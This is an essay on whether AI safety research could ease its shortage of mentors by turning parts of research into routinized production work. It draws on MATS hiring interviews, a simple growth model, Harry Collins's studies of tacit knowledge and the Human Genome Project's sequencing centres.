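# Routinizing research into production work as a way past mentor bottlenecks

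## Why too few mentors can limit a research field

A research field has a mentor bottleneck when its growth depends on how many newcomers its experienced researchers can supervise well. Such a field may grow slowly even with ample money and many applicants, because most researchers learn by apprenticeship. They work for months or years beside a skilled researcher and learn how to choose a problem, how to get an experiment to run and when to drop it. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which means skill and judgement that people have not written down and perhaps cannot.

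Some research efforts have used large numbers of people without training them all in this way. They routinized part of the work by turning tasks that had needed an expert's judgement into fixed steps that others could carry out and check. The result is production work, which is repeated work toward a specified output. Managers judge it by its volume, cost and error rate. The large centres of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the human genetic sequence, routinized DNA sequencing, and staff with little training came to do most of it.

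AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, still relies heavily on apprenticeship, and people who hire for it complain of too few mentors. Whether production work could help depends on whether mentors really are scarce, and on what apprentices get from a mentor that they couldn't get from a manual.

### What employers told MATS

MATS, one of the field's main apprenticeship programmes, began in late 2021. When recruiting for summer 2026, it reported more than 500 past researchers and over 100 mentors from AI companies, government institutes and non-profits. Fellows work full-time with one or more mentors for 10 to 12 weeks, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* programme page, and some then get an extension of six months or more.

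In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*. MATS chose the organizations using its own knowledge of the field and tried to cover companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most of the interviews dealt with technical research and some with policy.

Teichman concluded that a shortage of senior people who can supervise others is a major bottleneck for technical organizations. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, and extra funding does not change that. So organizations hire people who need almost no supervision, mostly people who are already senior, a practice Teichman calls "hyper-selectivity". But senior researchers were once juniors whom somebody trained, so an organization that cannot spare the time to train juniors depends on others to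 do it.

The shortage also affects how employers hire. Because they need to avoid bad hires, they trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a colleague they know, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A newcomer therefore needs a mentor both to teach them and to vouch for them. Employers told Teichman that three months of a fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Some suggested four-week work trials purely for screening, which could screen four or five times as many candidates. These trials would help employers find people who are nearly ready but would do little to increase the number of such people.

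MATS had openly acknowledged this limit before. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues wrote that the skills take years to develop and the programme's research phase lasted ten weeks, so its success depended heavily on picking the right people. MATS preferred applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there".

Teichman presents the findings from 23 interviews as a synthesis of impressions, with no tally of how many interviewees held each view. There is also no figure for how many juniors one senior researcher can handle, which would be the most useful number. MATS runs a mentorship programme on donations, so it has some interest in the conclusion that mentorship is scarce. Some larger organizations clearly had room for more people but could not hire them because of internal limits on headcount. Employers' choosiness alone is weak evidence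 of a mentor shortage, since an employer with hundreds of applicants would be choosy anyway. But employers pass over talented juniors in favour of people who can work alone, which gives the account some support because it makes sense if supervision is scarce.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

Some researchers need more mentoring than others. MATS sorts them into three rough types, which yams and colleagues described after an earlier round of 31 interviews.

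An Iterator is a strong experimenter who learns quickly from each experiment and moves on to the next. Even an inexperienced Iterator can be useful to a team with many experiments to run, and the safety teams at the big AI companies had long backlogs. According to yams and colleagues, a technically able person who is given a problem and a community can become an arguably useful researcher fairly soon.

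Connectors link experimental work to theory and start new lines of research. They take much longer to develop. According to MATS, people get better at reasoning about AI safety only by practicing it, preferably in conversation with a range of experts, who have little time. Inexperienced Connectors tend not to contribute much while they learn. When yams and colleagues asked one interviewee whether the organization could use another "big ideas" person, the interviewee replied that there were already plenty around whose ideas were not very good.

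An Amplifier knows enough to be useful as a researcher but is strongest at managing people and projects or explaining the work to others. People become Amplifiers through ordinary professional experience, and organizations often hire them from outside the field. Demand for them became strong as an organization approached about 20 staff.

In 2024 almost everyone wanted Iterators and few wanted Connectors, because a small organization typically exists to pursue the ideas of the one Connector who founded it. By late 2025 Iterators were still most in demand, but a majority of the technical organizations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experiments. Commenting on the findings, Teichman said that AI companies now want Iterators with "extreme research taste", the ability to judge which questions and approaches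 are worth pursuing. Teichman calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate.

Iterators differ from production workers, who follow steps that somebody else has settled. An Iterator decides what to do next based on the last result, and good ones do this by intuition, without stopping to write down their reasons. Turning some of an Iterator's work into production work means finding the parts where the next step does not depend on that intuition.

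### Is mentor time really so scarce?

Ryan Kidd, also of MATS, instead sees the main constraint as a lack of training programmes and of people who found organizations. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, reports that applications from would-be mentors were growing 1.5-fold a year and applications from would-be fellows faster still, while the number of researchers working in the field grew only 1.25-fold.

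In reply to a critic, Kidd said that MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 and expected to accept 27% for winter 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of fellowship applicants it accepted fell from 33% to 4.3%. These figures suggest that MATS had too few places for the mentors and students who wanted to work together. Half an hour a week also doesn't seem like much to ask of a mentor, and many researchers would apparently give it gladly.

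This doesn't settle the matter, for two reasons. First, people who offer to mentor aren't necessarily good at it, and a committee that rejects most applicants presumably thinks some of them are not. Second, a weekly half-hour call lets a junior borrow a mentor's judgement, but acquiring that judgement probably takes years of proposing ideas to someone who can tell the good ones from the bad. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave (2024) gives the example of a research idea that could easily take six months to test, when an experienced mentor should see at once how promising it is.

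If that is right, Kidd and Teichman are mostly describing different things. Many researchers can spare a weekly meeting for one season, but far fewer can train a junior colleague to work independently, and employers say they lack people who can do this.

### How fast a field of apprentices can grow

A small model shows which quantities matter. Let M be the number of mentors. Each supervises s juniors at a time, so the field has sM juniors in training. If training takes T years, about sM/T of them finish each year. A share g of those who finish go on to become mentors, which adds sgM/T mentors a year. Meanwhile a fraction a of existing mentors leave or stop mentoring each year, which removes aM. Dividing by M gives the yearly growth rate of the number of mentors:

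growth rate = sg/T − a

In a hypothetical field, each mentor has three juniors, training takes three years, 30% of trainees become mentors, and 5% of mentors are lost each year. Then sg/T is 3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.30, and the growth rate is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, or 25% a year. The number of mentors doubles in about 3.1 years, and so does the number of juniors the field can hold, because it is always s times M.

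| Change to the example | s | T | g | a | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| Training takes five years | 3 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 13% | 5.7 years |
| Twice as many mentors leave | 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Twice as many juniors each, equally well trained | 6 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 55% | 1.6 years |
| Twice as many juniors each, a third as likely to become mentors | 6 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 15% | 5.0 years |

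The formula has no term for money. Money can help a little, for instance by persuading mentors to stay, but it does not give them more hours in the week. The last two rows of the table show why assigning more juniors to each mentor is risky. Doubling s more than doubles the growth rate if the juniors are as well trained as before. If thinner supervision cuts their chance of becoming mentors to a third, the field ends up growing more slowly than before, though the policy will seem to work for the first few years because there will be more juniors.

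The formula gives a figure that is somewhat too high for a fast-growing field. It assumes that a third of the trainees finish each year, but when every intake is bigger than the last, most trainees are recent arrivals. If everyone takes exactly three years, correcting for this lowers the 25% to about 20%.

Kidd writes of growing AI safety 10- to 100-fold in eight years, and the model gives a feel for what that would take. Growth of 25% a year multiplies a field by six over eight years. Tenfold growth needs 33% a year and a hundredfold needs 78%. With the other figures in the example unchanged, the simple formula requires nearly four juniors per mentor for the first and more than eight for the second. (The 25% in the example happens to match the growth Kidd reports for researchers at work. That is a coincidence, and many other combinations of s, g, T and a would give the same number.)

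The model counts every mentor as equal, so it leaves out how rapid growth can make mentoring worse. One comment on *AI safety undervalues founders* calls this problem "Eternal September", an old internet expression for an endless flood of newcomers. When a field grows too fast, new people have to teach others before they have fully absorbed what the older ones know. People who know MATS well disagree about whether this has already begun there. One critic of Kidd's post thought it obvious that the typical fellow had got worse over several cohorts, and complained that many could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disputed this, saying that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all gone up. Both could be right, because a programme can select for higher coding scores and end up with fellows who understand less about what the field is for.

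### The TEA laser

If people could learn research by reading, one good handbook could train everybody, and s would have no limit. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how the skill of building a new kind of laser spread from one laboratory to another. He found able physicists who tried to learn it from written sources and could not.

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser uses carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. When it was developed, nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half that pressure. At high pressure, an electric discharge through the gas tends to collapse into an arc, like a spark, but the laser needs the discharge to stay even. The TEA laser fires the current across the tube in pulses too short for an arc to build up. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had one running in early 1968 and announced it in early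 1970, after two years of military secrecy.

The TEA laser suited a study of learning because it either works or doesn't, which leaves little room for argument about whether a laboratory has learned to build one. It was also small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built or were building TEA lasers. He toured them, interviewed their members in depth, and later interviewed scientists at the North American laboratories that the technique had come from.

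Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. Several had tried, and the written sources included unpublished drafts and internal reports as well as journal articles. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits and telephone calls to a laboratory that already had a working laser, or from someone who moved between the two. Four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped involved someone moving for a long stay.

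Secrecy was partly to blame. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The British universities saw each other as rivals, and some scientists would answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing. But secrecy cannot explain the cases in which the experts themselves did not know what made the laser work. One expert had four theories about this, which contradicted each other. A scientist at Origin looked at another laboratory's successful laser and saw from experience that it depended on the inductance of the transformer. People then thought the transformer hardly mattered, so no set of instructions would have mentioned its inductance.

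The electrodes are the best example. One laboratory passed on their shape as a set of equations, which gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that tried to meet this standard found it impossible. Another British laboratory had roughly filed its electrodes to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both kinds worked perfectly. Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. The equations were correct but still misled the reader, because they didn't show how much precision was enough.

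Contact with someone who had built the laser solved this sort of problem. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and so could pass on information but not the skill.

The story also contains a small mentor bottleneck. Most British laboratories depended on one government laboratory, which Collins calls Grimbledon, because it was far ahead and had no reason to fear competition. As enquiries piled up, Grimbledon became harder to approach. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that demands for lectures and conference appearances had stopped his development work for a year, during which he travelled 86,000 miles.

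Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins admits that a new experimental technique suits his argument unusually well, since nobody had yet had time to learn it as a student. Later publications were also better. One gave scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory that was trying to build a laser from it first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct. Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed.

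### Two kinds of tacit knowledge

Nearly thirty years later, Collins described a second case in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), the measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after it is set ringing. Physicists in Moscow had reported extremely long times for about 20 years, but no Western laboratory could get similar times until a Glasgow group did in the summer of 1999. This followed an exchange of visits in which a Moscow physicist twice spent a week working in the Glasgow laboratory. A member of the Glasgow group then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Someone who had learned the technique could now teach it to others, which is the step that g represents in the growth formula.

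Collins defines tacit knowledge here as things that scientists can pass on in person but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in words, diagrams or formulae. Whether research can be routinized depends on whether its tacit knowledge cannot be set out this way or just has not been yet.

Much tacit knowledge has just not been written down. Experts keep some tricks to themselves, and journals have no room for others. An expert and a learner may attend to different details, so the expert does not think to mention what the learner does not think to ask about. Or the expert may never have noticed a habit that matters, like the physicists who did not know that their transformer was important. Someone who watches closely and experiments a little can discover such things and write them down. Other knowledge is easy to show but very hard to describe, such as how tight a clamp should feel.

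The other kind of knowledge may be impossible to write down. People learn their native language by living among speakers, and they form correct sentences without knowing how they do it. Collins thinks parts of experimental practice are like that. He leaves open whether science will one day fully explain such abilities, but for now people can learn them only from other people. In a later book, reviewed by Taber (2013), Collins argued that much of this knowledge lies in the society around the individual. One of his examples was laboratory skill that spreads only when laboratories exchange staff. He told an interviewer in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that doing science is more like "learning a language or culture" than following formulae.

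Nobody has shown whether research taste can be written down. An experienced researcher who dismisses an idea in a minute may be drawing on a dozen past failures that someone could list on a page, or on a feel for the field that no list would reproduce. In a field as young as AI safety, a lot of knowledge is probably unwritten only because nobody has got round to writing it down, which is a reason to try.

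Collins names four ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine. People talk to each other until the hidden details are obvious, or the science advances enough to explain what mattered. The skill may also spread through a community while staying tacit, but this is a form of apprenticeship, so the formula still limits its speed. Or someone packages the procedure in a "turnkey" form that people can use without having the skill. Packaging means that the number of users no longer depends on the number of mentors, because many more people can use a procedure than could have invented or repaired it.

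The proposal is for a field short of mentors to deliberately routinize as much of its work as it can. People who choose the problems and design the procedures would still train as apprentices. Everyone else would do work that experienced researchers had redesigned to require no apprenticeship. Their number could grow with the budget instead of with M, although designing the procedures would take time that mentors could otherwise spend with juniors.

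## How the genome centres turned sequencing into production work

In the 1980s people learned DNA sequencing by apprenticeship, much as physicists learned to build the TEA laser. Within about ten years, a laboratory near Cambridge was hiring school leavers to do much of the work. In *The Common Thread* (2002), John Sulston, the biologist who ran the laboratory, describes how he and his colleagues divided the skill into separate tasks. They had not planned to do this, and began only after their usual way of working had failed.

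### How to read a piece of DNA

DNA is a long molecule that carries information in the order of four chemical units, the bases A, C, G and T. Its two strands pair up, A with T and C with G, so the order on one strand determines the order on the other. Sequencing DNA means finding the order of its bases. The human genome, one full set of human DNA, has about three billion of them.

The genome centres used a method that Frederick Sanger had invented in Cambridge in the 1970s, which copies a DNA strand many times and makes the copying stop at random places. A scientist starts with many identical single strands, called the template, and adds a primer, a short fragment that sticks to one known spot. An enzyme then extends the primer one base at a time, following the template. The supply of bases includes an altered version of one of them, which ends the chain wherever the enzyme adds it. The scientist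 prepares four such mixtures in separate tubes, one for each base.

Suppose the enzyme is building the sequence GATCA. In the tube with the altered A, some chains stop after two bases and others after five, because an A belongs in those places. Chains in the G tube stop after one base, in the T tube after three and in the C tube after four. The scientist loads the four mixtures side by side on a slab of gel and applies an electric field, which pulls short chains through the gel faster than long ones. The scientist then notes which tube each chain came from, from shortest to longest, and reads G, A, T, C, A.

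Real reads were a few hundred bases long. At first scientists made the chains visible with a radioactive label and photographic film. Cordelia Langford, an early member of Sulston's staff, remembers running a ruler across the film and reading every base by eye (interview in Genetics Unzipped, *Cordelia Langford*). In the late 1980s companies began to sell machines that used fluorescent dyes instead and recorded the result directly in a computer.

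To sequence DNA longer than one read, Sanger's group broke it into random fragments, read part of each and looked for overlaps between the reads, a method called shotgun sequencing. Random reads cover some places many times and miss others, so the group kept sequencing until it had read about ten times as many bases as the DNA contained.

### The arithmetic of 1985

In May 1985 about a dozen scientists met at Santa Cruz in California to discuss whether anyone could sequence the whole human genome. They estimated that one person could sequence 100,000 bases a year. At that rate three billion bases would take 30,000 person-years, or 2,000 people working for 15 years. Sulston, who was there, calls this estimate very optimistic. Bart Barrell, one of the world's most experienced sequencers, said his own group worked at about half that rate, which would double the labour. A few years later Barrell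 was finishing a five-year project to sequence a virus with some 240,000 bases, then the largest genome anyone had sequenced.

Participants at the Santa Cruz meeting decided that a complete human sequence was not feasible yet, and workshops over the next year did not make it look any easier. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the planners' estimates rose from hundreds of person-years to tens of thousands.

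Apprenticeship could hardly have supplied 2,000 expert sequencers, and that many experts probably would not have wanted the job. Some early critics thought the scale and repetition would put off the best scientists. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos (2003) say in *The Human Genome Project* that the critics were wrong, because many able people joined to work on the new technology and to be part of something that would happen only once. (Francis Collins, a geneticist, led the American side of the project from 1993, and Morgan and Patrinos managed it for two other large funders.) But the people who came to invent machines and software had not come to fill tubes for 15 years, so other people had to do that work.

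Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist who had shared a Nobel Prize with Sanger, wanted to set up something like a sequencing factory. In 1986 he estimated that sequencing the human genome would cost $3 billion, a dollar a base, which caused an uproar among biologists who expected the money to come out of their own grants. Gilbert (1986) conceded in *Two Cheers for Human Gene Sequencing* that biologists could not yet tell from the sequence alone what the genes were or how they worked. The larger goal was to predict a protein's shape and function from a stretch of DNA. On this view the sequence is a raw material for other people's research, which one specialist supplier can produce for everybody.

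Gilbert tried to become that supplier with a planned Genome Corporation, which would have sold clones, data and sequencing services to universities and industry. On 15 October 1987, Harvard's student newspaper reported that he meant to start it that autumn (Yoo, 1987, *Gilbert Plans New Company*). Four days later the stock market crashed, and the company never got going.

Leroy Hood emphasized machines more. His laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, where Lloyd Smith worked on the project, had developed the first fluorescent sequencer. In *No: And Anyway, The HGP Isn't 'Big Science'*, Hood wrote that molecular biology had sophisticated concepts but that its routine tasks were "repetitive, manual labor". He wanted engineers, chemists and computer scientists to work with biologists to automate them. Both proposals separated making the sequence from studying it, and neither needed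 thousands of people who could do both.

In 1991 James Watson, who then led the American genome project, said that automation let "virtually any monkey" do sequencing. He was attacking an attempt to patent gene fragments, and arguing that sequencing them took no invention. His description of the laboratories was premature, because they had only just begun to find out which parts of the work a newcomer could do.

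### One piece of DNA through the pipeline

Sulston's laboratory in Cambridge and Robert Waterston's at Washington University in St. Louis worked out much of this. In 1989 Sulston and Waterston agreed with Watson to sequence three million of the about 100 million bases in the genome of a small worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, as a three-year trial. The two laboratories later used much the same pipeline to sequence human DNA.

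The work began with a map of how cloned stretches of DNA overlapped. To make a clone, biologists insert a stretch of DNA into bacteria, which copy it whenever they divide and can be stored in a freezer. The worm clones held about 40,000 bases each. For human DNA, the centres used larger clones, which hold 90,000 to 300,000 bases according to *Highlights of Research Progress*, a US Department of Energy report. To find overlaps, Sulston and Alan Coulson, formerly Sanger's assistant, cut each clone up with enzymes and sorted the pieces by size on a gel, which produced a pattern of bands like a bar code. Two clones with partly matching patterns probably shared some DNA. Making the worm map occupied a handful of experts from 1983 to 1989, and Sulston learned a programming language to do it.

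The next step was to make a subclone library by breaking a mapped clone into random fragments short enough to sequence and putting each fragment into bacteria. This step was temperamental, and in Cambridge it held up everything else until Sulston took it on himself. In St. Louis, the early clones would not assemble and left huge gaps. The team there traced the trouble to its libraries. Cambridge did not have the same problem, so the two teams worked through the protocol together. According to an explanation Sulston quotes, St. Louis was not keeping one extraction step cold enough, which partly melted the DNA. The physicists in Harry Collins's study had the same sort of trouble with the inductance of a transformer. Once the two sequencing teams had found the cause, they could add it to the instructions.

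The middle of the pipeline was more forgiving. It took dexterity and care but little knowledge of biology, and people without scientific qualifications came to do it. Staff grew up each subclone and extracted its DNA as a template, then used a pipette, a hand-held tool for moving small volumes of liquid, to combine the template with the enzyme and the bases. They loaded the products on to a sequencing machine, which drew them through a gel and recorded the coloured dyes. Later machines sent each sample through its own fine tube, or capillary, instead of a lane in a shared slab of gel. Sulston, the director, was still taking weekend turns at loading the machines in November 1994, when a van hit his motorcycle on his way to work one Saturday. When he woke up in hospital, he tried to get out of bed to go and load them.

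Software then converted the colours into letters, a step called base calling, which Langford had once done with a ruler. Another program compared the reads and joined those that overlapped. Sanger's group had at first done this assembly with pencil and paper. Human DNA was harder to assemble because about half of it closely resembles sequences elsewhere in the genome. Sulston compares the task to a jigsaw in which half the pieces show either grass or sky. By the end of 1994 Phil Green, a mathematician who had worked with Waterston, had written phrap, a program that found the best match for each repeated piece and handled human DNA far better than earlier programs.

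People were still needed at the end because random reads left gaps in the sequence. Reading a worm clone of 40,000 bases ten times over, in reads of 500 bases, takes 40,000 × 10 / 500 = 800 reads. If the reads fell entirely at random, the chance that all of them missed a given base would be about e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000, and the assembly would lack only about two bases. The real gaps were bigger because some stretches of worm DNA would not grow in bacteria, so random reads could never cover them, and the chemistry gave poor results on others.

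Closing the gaps and resolving the doubtful letters was called finishing. A finisher sat at a screen and compared the assembled sequence with the raw data, which appeared as four coloured traces, one for each base. The finisher then corrected the sequence by eye or ordered another reaction to get more data. Each problem was a little different, and the finisher had to work out what had gone wrong before choosing a fix.

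### "Everyone did everything"

Sulston's first team did not work like this. He had never supervised more than one technician and thought he had done that badly. Every morning he worried about finding the technician something to do. When he and Waterston worked out that they each needed about ten people, Sulston vaguely imagined several more pairs like himself and Coulson, who had shared everything as equals.

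He advertised for graduates and people with PhDs, hired about half a dozen, and "at first everyone did everything". Groups that sequenced by hand had always worked this way. It suited graduates, who liked learning all the skills, and a time when the techniques were changing fast. But it took too long for each person to learn everything. The results were also erratic. Different parts of the process kept going wrong, and it was hard to find out which had failed.

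Faults were hard to find when each person did every step. If six people each take their own samples through eight steps, a bad result could come from any of 48 combinations of person and step. When one person or a small group carries out a single step for the whole laboratory, a fault in that step affects everyone's data at once, so the others can tell where to look.

So the team began to divide up the jobs. At first Sulston took over only the library-making, which got things moving quickly and let him try different ways of breaking up the DNA. The others still did the rest, including finishing. The bigger change came with the next round of hiring, when the existing staff, who by then knew the whole process, became full-time finishers and helped to develop the methods. The new recruits prepared the templates and ran the reactions, and could train as finishers later.

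The recruits did not need academic qualifications. Sulston judged them on their school record, an interview and a pipetting test, which he considered very important. He showed each candidate how to use a pipette and invited them to try. Pipetting is simple, but he thought the way a person did it indicated how good they were with their hands. A good protocol specified which liquids to mix, but recruits already needed the dexterity to follow it.

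Sulston describes his management principle as bringing people in, finding out what they do better than he does, and handing that work to them. He fills any gaps himself until he can pass those on too. The most experienced person therefore spends their time on whichever step is holding up the rest, whereas a mentor with ten apprentices has to help each of them with every step and start again when the next ten arrive.

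In 1993 the team moved to the village of Hinxton and became the core of the Sanger Centre, funded by the British government's Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity. The staff grew from 15 to 80 in the first year. Sulston and Jane Rogers, who shared the recruiting, advertised in the *Cambridge Evening News* and hired people ranging from school leavers to a philosophy graduate. Rogers has accused Sulston of favouring women who had worked as barmaids. He admits he cared more about practical competence than paper qualifications.

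An organization like this needed managers, which Sulston had not expected. He assumed that somebody would tell him if there was a problem. A trainer surveyed the hundred or so staff and found that they thought the centre was badly run. The directors then set up a more formal hierarchy. It helped that they could hire people with management skills from outside. Murray Cairns, who persuaded them to get the training, had spent years in a brewing company. Rogers had been a scientist and then an administrator at the Medical Research Council. AI safety organizations likewise often look outside the field for the people MATS calls Amplifiers, so managers of production work need not come from the small supply of research mentors.

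### What took the expert's place

The genome centres opened sequencing work to newcomers by using different substitutes for expertise at different steps, rather than through a single invention. They kept experts on some steps.

| Step | How experts had done it | What took over |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Matched bar codes and drew the overlaps in pencil | Scanner and software, with an expert correcting them |
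| Subclone library | Relied on a feel for conditions that the protocol left out | A better protocol, after Sulston had made the libraries himself |
| Template preparation and reactions | Did them along with everything else | A protocol and a narrower job, later some robots |
| Gel run | Ran radioactive gels and exposed film | Fluorescent machine |
| Base calling | Read the film by eye | Software |
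| Assembly | Compared reads in a notebook | Software |
| Finishing | Used judgement built up over the whole process | Better display software and a full-time job, but still a skilled person |

The narrower job came early, cost little and did not depend on a new machine. Sulston thought he could have sequenced the worm on film if necessary. The machines saved labour and gave cleaner records, but their makers did not design them for a pipeline. The US Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project* describes the standard sequencers, made by Applied Biosystems (ABI), as "closed-box" instruments. ABI had good reason to keep them running reliably in a standard way, even if that was less than optimal, while the big centres wanted to push them to the limit.

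Finishers needed to see the coloured traces beside the assembled sequence, but ABI's software did not pass the traces to the assembly program in a useful form. The laboratories therefore printed the traces and leafed through them in bound notebooks. One Sunday Sulston sat down with printouts and worked out the layout of ABI's data files. Within days a colleague's group had written a program that displayed the traces on screen. Finishers still had to use their judgement, but the program removed the clerical work of handling printed traces. Sulston says that this transformed the laboratory's productivity.

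Improvements of this kind had to continue while the pipeline ran. Existing staff made some of them, since finishers also took part in technical development, but specialists made more. Elaine Mardis, whom Waterston hired from industry in 1993, told Inside Precision Medicine that nobody sold machines for mundane jobs such as picking bacterial colonies off a plate. Her group of engineers and molecular biologists built their own.

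Development and production got in each other's way. In *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*, Schloss quotes the geneticist Richard Myers as saying that anyone who changes something in a working pipeline will "mess up your production". Myers's solution was a development group almost separate from production but close to it, because the people on the production line knew which step was slowing everyone down. Myers and others from the project also visited a Motorola mobile phone factory in Illinois to see how an assembly line worked, and were impressed by the checks at every step. Schloss uses the word "harden" for much of the developers' work, which meant standardizing and streamlining a procedure that had worked only acceptably well until it produced good data cheaply and at scale. Myers found this work pretty boring in some ways because it involved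 no shiny new technology.

The centres still needed experts with research skill to develop the pipeline, but they needed fewer of them, because one improvement to a protocol or a program helped everyone who used it.

### Staff, machines and output

By 1994 the centres at Hinxton and St. Louis each had a couple of hundred people and dozens of machines, and worked seven days a week. Langford, who was roughly employee number 70 at the Sanger Centre, recalled in Genetics Unzipped that it eventually grew to about 400 people, all working on one project.

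The machines also improved. Waterston's first one took 24 samples and ran once a day, for 14 to 16 hours, and his team was proud to get it running twice. According to Sulston, a rival sequencer refused to believe that St. Louis ran its machines twice a day, seven days a week, and so greatly overestimated the project's equipment costs. By the time Sulston wrote his memoir, a machine could take 96 samples eight times a day, for a total of 768. The 800 reads for a single worm clone would have taken 33 days on the first machine's original schedule and about one day on the later machine. Some laboratories had a hundred or more of the later machines.

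In 1985 Barrell estimated output at roughly 50,000 bases per person per year. The plan for the worm trial gave each laboratory ten people and three years to sequence 1.5 million bases, which is the same rate. In 1994 each centre was producing ten million bases a year or fewer with a couple of hundred people, which is again 50,000 per person at best. These figures are crude, because the two laboratories easily beat their target for the trial and the 1994 headcount includes mappers, programmers, administrators and people who had only just arrived. Still, dividing up the work let people with far less training produce roughly as much as Barrell's experts, though at first it does not seem to have made them much more productive than that.

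The large gains per person came later. Sulston says that output from the main centres rose twentyfold in about five years from the mid-1990s, because existing methods became steadily more efficient, without any miraculous new technology. If the Sanger Centre was typical and its staff roughly doubled over that time, each person was producing about ten times as much. The early stage is more encouraging for a field with too few mentors, because the centres could already hire widely before they had the best machines.

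Collins and colleagues report that by January 2000, 20 centres in six countries were together sequencing 1,000 bases a second around the clock. At that rate, it would take them five weeks to read as many bases as the human genome contains. In the mid-1980s, even the best-equipped laboratory had managed only about 1,000 bases a day.

Celera Genomics, a private competitor that set out in 1998 to sequence the human genome, soon worked on a similar scale. It filled a building with new capillary machines. MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life* describes a "gene factory" with 257 of them in rows and two enormous air conditioning units outside. *The Celera paper* (Weitzman, 2001) gives a later count of 300 machines producing 175,000 reads a day. Investors had backed Gilbert's idea of a sequencing company about ten years after the crash.

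### Raw bases and finished bases

The 1,000 bases a second were raw bases, straight off the machines. A finished base is one in the final sequence that overlapping reads have confirmed, after a finisher has dealt with any problem. It takes several raw bases to make one finished base, so a finished base costs much more, and people who quote the cost of sequencing do not always say which they mean.

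The worm trial had a budget of $4.5 million for three million finished bases, or $1.50 each. Sulston says the main centres spent about 75 cents a base in the mid-1990s and less than 15 cents five years later, presumably for finished sequence. By November 2002 the project could produce about 1,400 million finished bases a year at about nine cents each, according to Collins and colleagues. Its official goal had been 500 million a year at 25 cents each.

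Raw bases cost far less. The US genome institute, the project's main American funder, began collecting detailed figures from its centres in 2001. Wetterstrand and LoTempio put the cost of a million raw bases at $5,292 in September 2001, or about half a cent each, and at $2,986 in March 2003. These figures include labour, chemicals, a share of the cost of the machines, and overheads, but not mapping or finishing.

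The two sets of figures show roughly where the money went. In September 2002 a million raw bases cost $3,414. If the centres read each base six to ten times, the raw reads for one finished base cost about 2 to 3.5 cents. That is a quarter to two-fifths of the nine cents, and most of the rest presumably went on mapping, assembly and finishing. The institute's figures also cover other organisms and may count costs differently, so this split is approximate. But it fits Sulston's account of the work. The centres had made the routine steps cheap, and much of the remaining cost was in the steps that still needed skilled people.

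The finished human sequence has 2.85 billion bases and 341 gaps, according to *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project and Genomics*. Even the finishers could not close those gaps with the methods they had.

### How fast a centre could grow

Once newcomers could do the routine work, training no longer limited hiring much. The Sanger Centre's staff grew more than fivefold in a year, faster than any apprenticeship programme could have managed. Output was harder to raise than staff numbers. Collins and colleagues write that everything they had learned by early 1999 indicated that attempts to increase production more than two- or threefold in a year "nearly always failed".

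They do not list the failures or explain the limit, but a possible reason is that a pipeline's output can rise only as fast as its slowest step allows. If a centre buys three times as many machines, it also needs three times as many templates, mapped clones and finishers, and a shortage of any of these will limit its output. New equipment also causes problems. The capillary machines that the centres depended on came straight off the production line in 1999 and performed poorly for the first few months.

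The twentyfold rise that Sulston reports works out at about 1.8 times a year, which is just inside the limit.

In February 1999, with less than 15% of the genome sequenced and Celera competing, Francis Collins proposed completing a rough draft 18 months early. The centres would have to raise production about tenfold within months. Their directors were worried but agreed, and the project announced its draft in June 2000. By then the centres had spent years putting automation, software and laboratory management systems in place, and aiming for a draft let them put off most of the finishing. The increase therefore came in the steps they had already routinized.

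Smaller laboratories found it hard to keep up. In 1995 Eric Lander, who ran a centre in Massachusetts, got into trouble for saying that two or three centres would end up doing the job. He told Sulston that it made no sense to have twenty places "inventing everything", and dismissed the earlier American efforts as a "cottage industry". Funding went roughly as he had predicted. Wetterstrand and LoTempio list twelve sequencing centres that the US institute funded in 2000, and the top three received about 87% of the money. This was partly deliberate, as the managers phased out centres that fell short on output or cost. A pipeline needs developers, managers and software however much it produces, so sequencing costs much less per base in a large centre.

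Even at the usual limit on their growth, sequencing centres could expand much faster than a field that relied on apprenticeship. The hypothetical field of apprentices, growing by 25% a year, would take more than ten years to become ten times as large. A centre that doubled its output every year would take a little over three years to increase it tenfold, and one that tripled it would take about two. This comparison somewhat overstates the centres' advantage, because apprenticeship produces people who can choose what to work on next, and the centres' growth is measured only in bases sequenced.

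## Checking the product instead of supervising the worker

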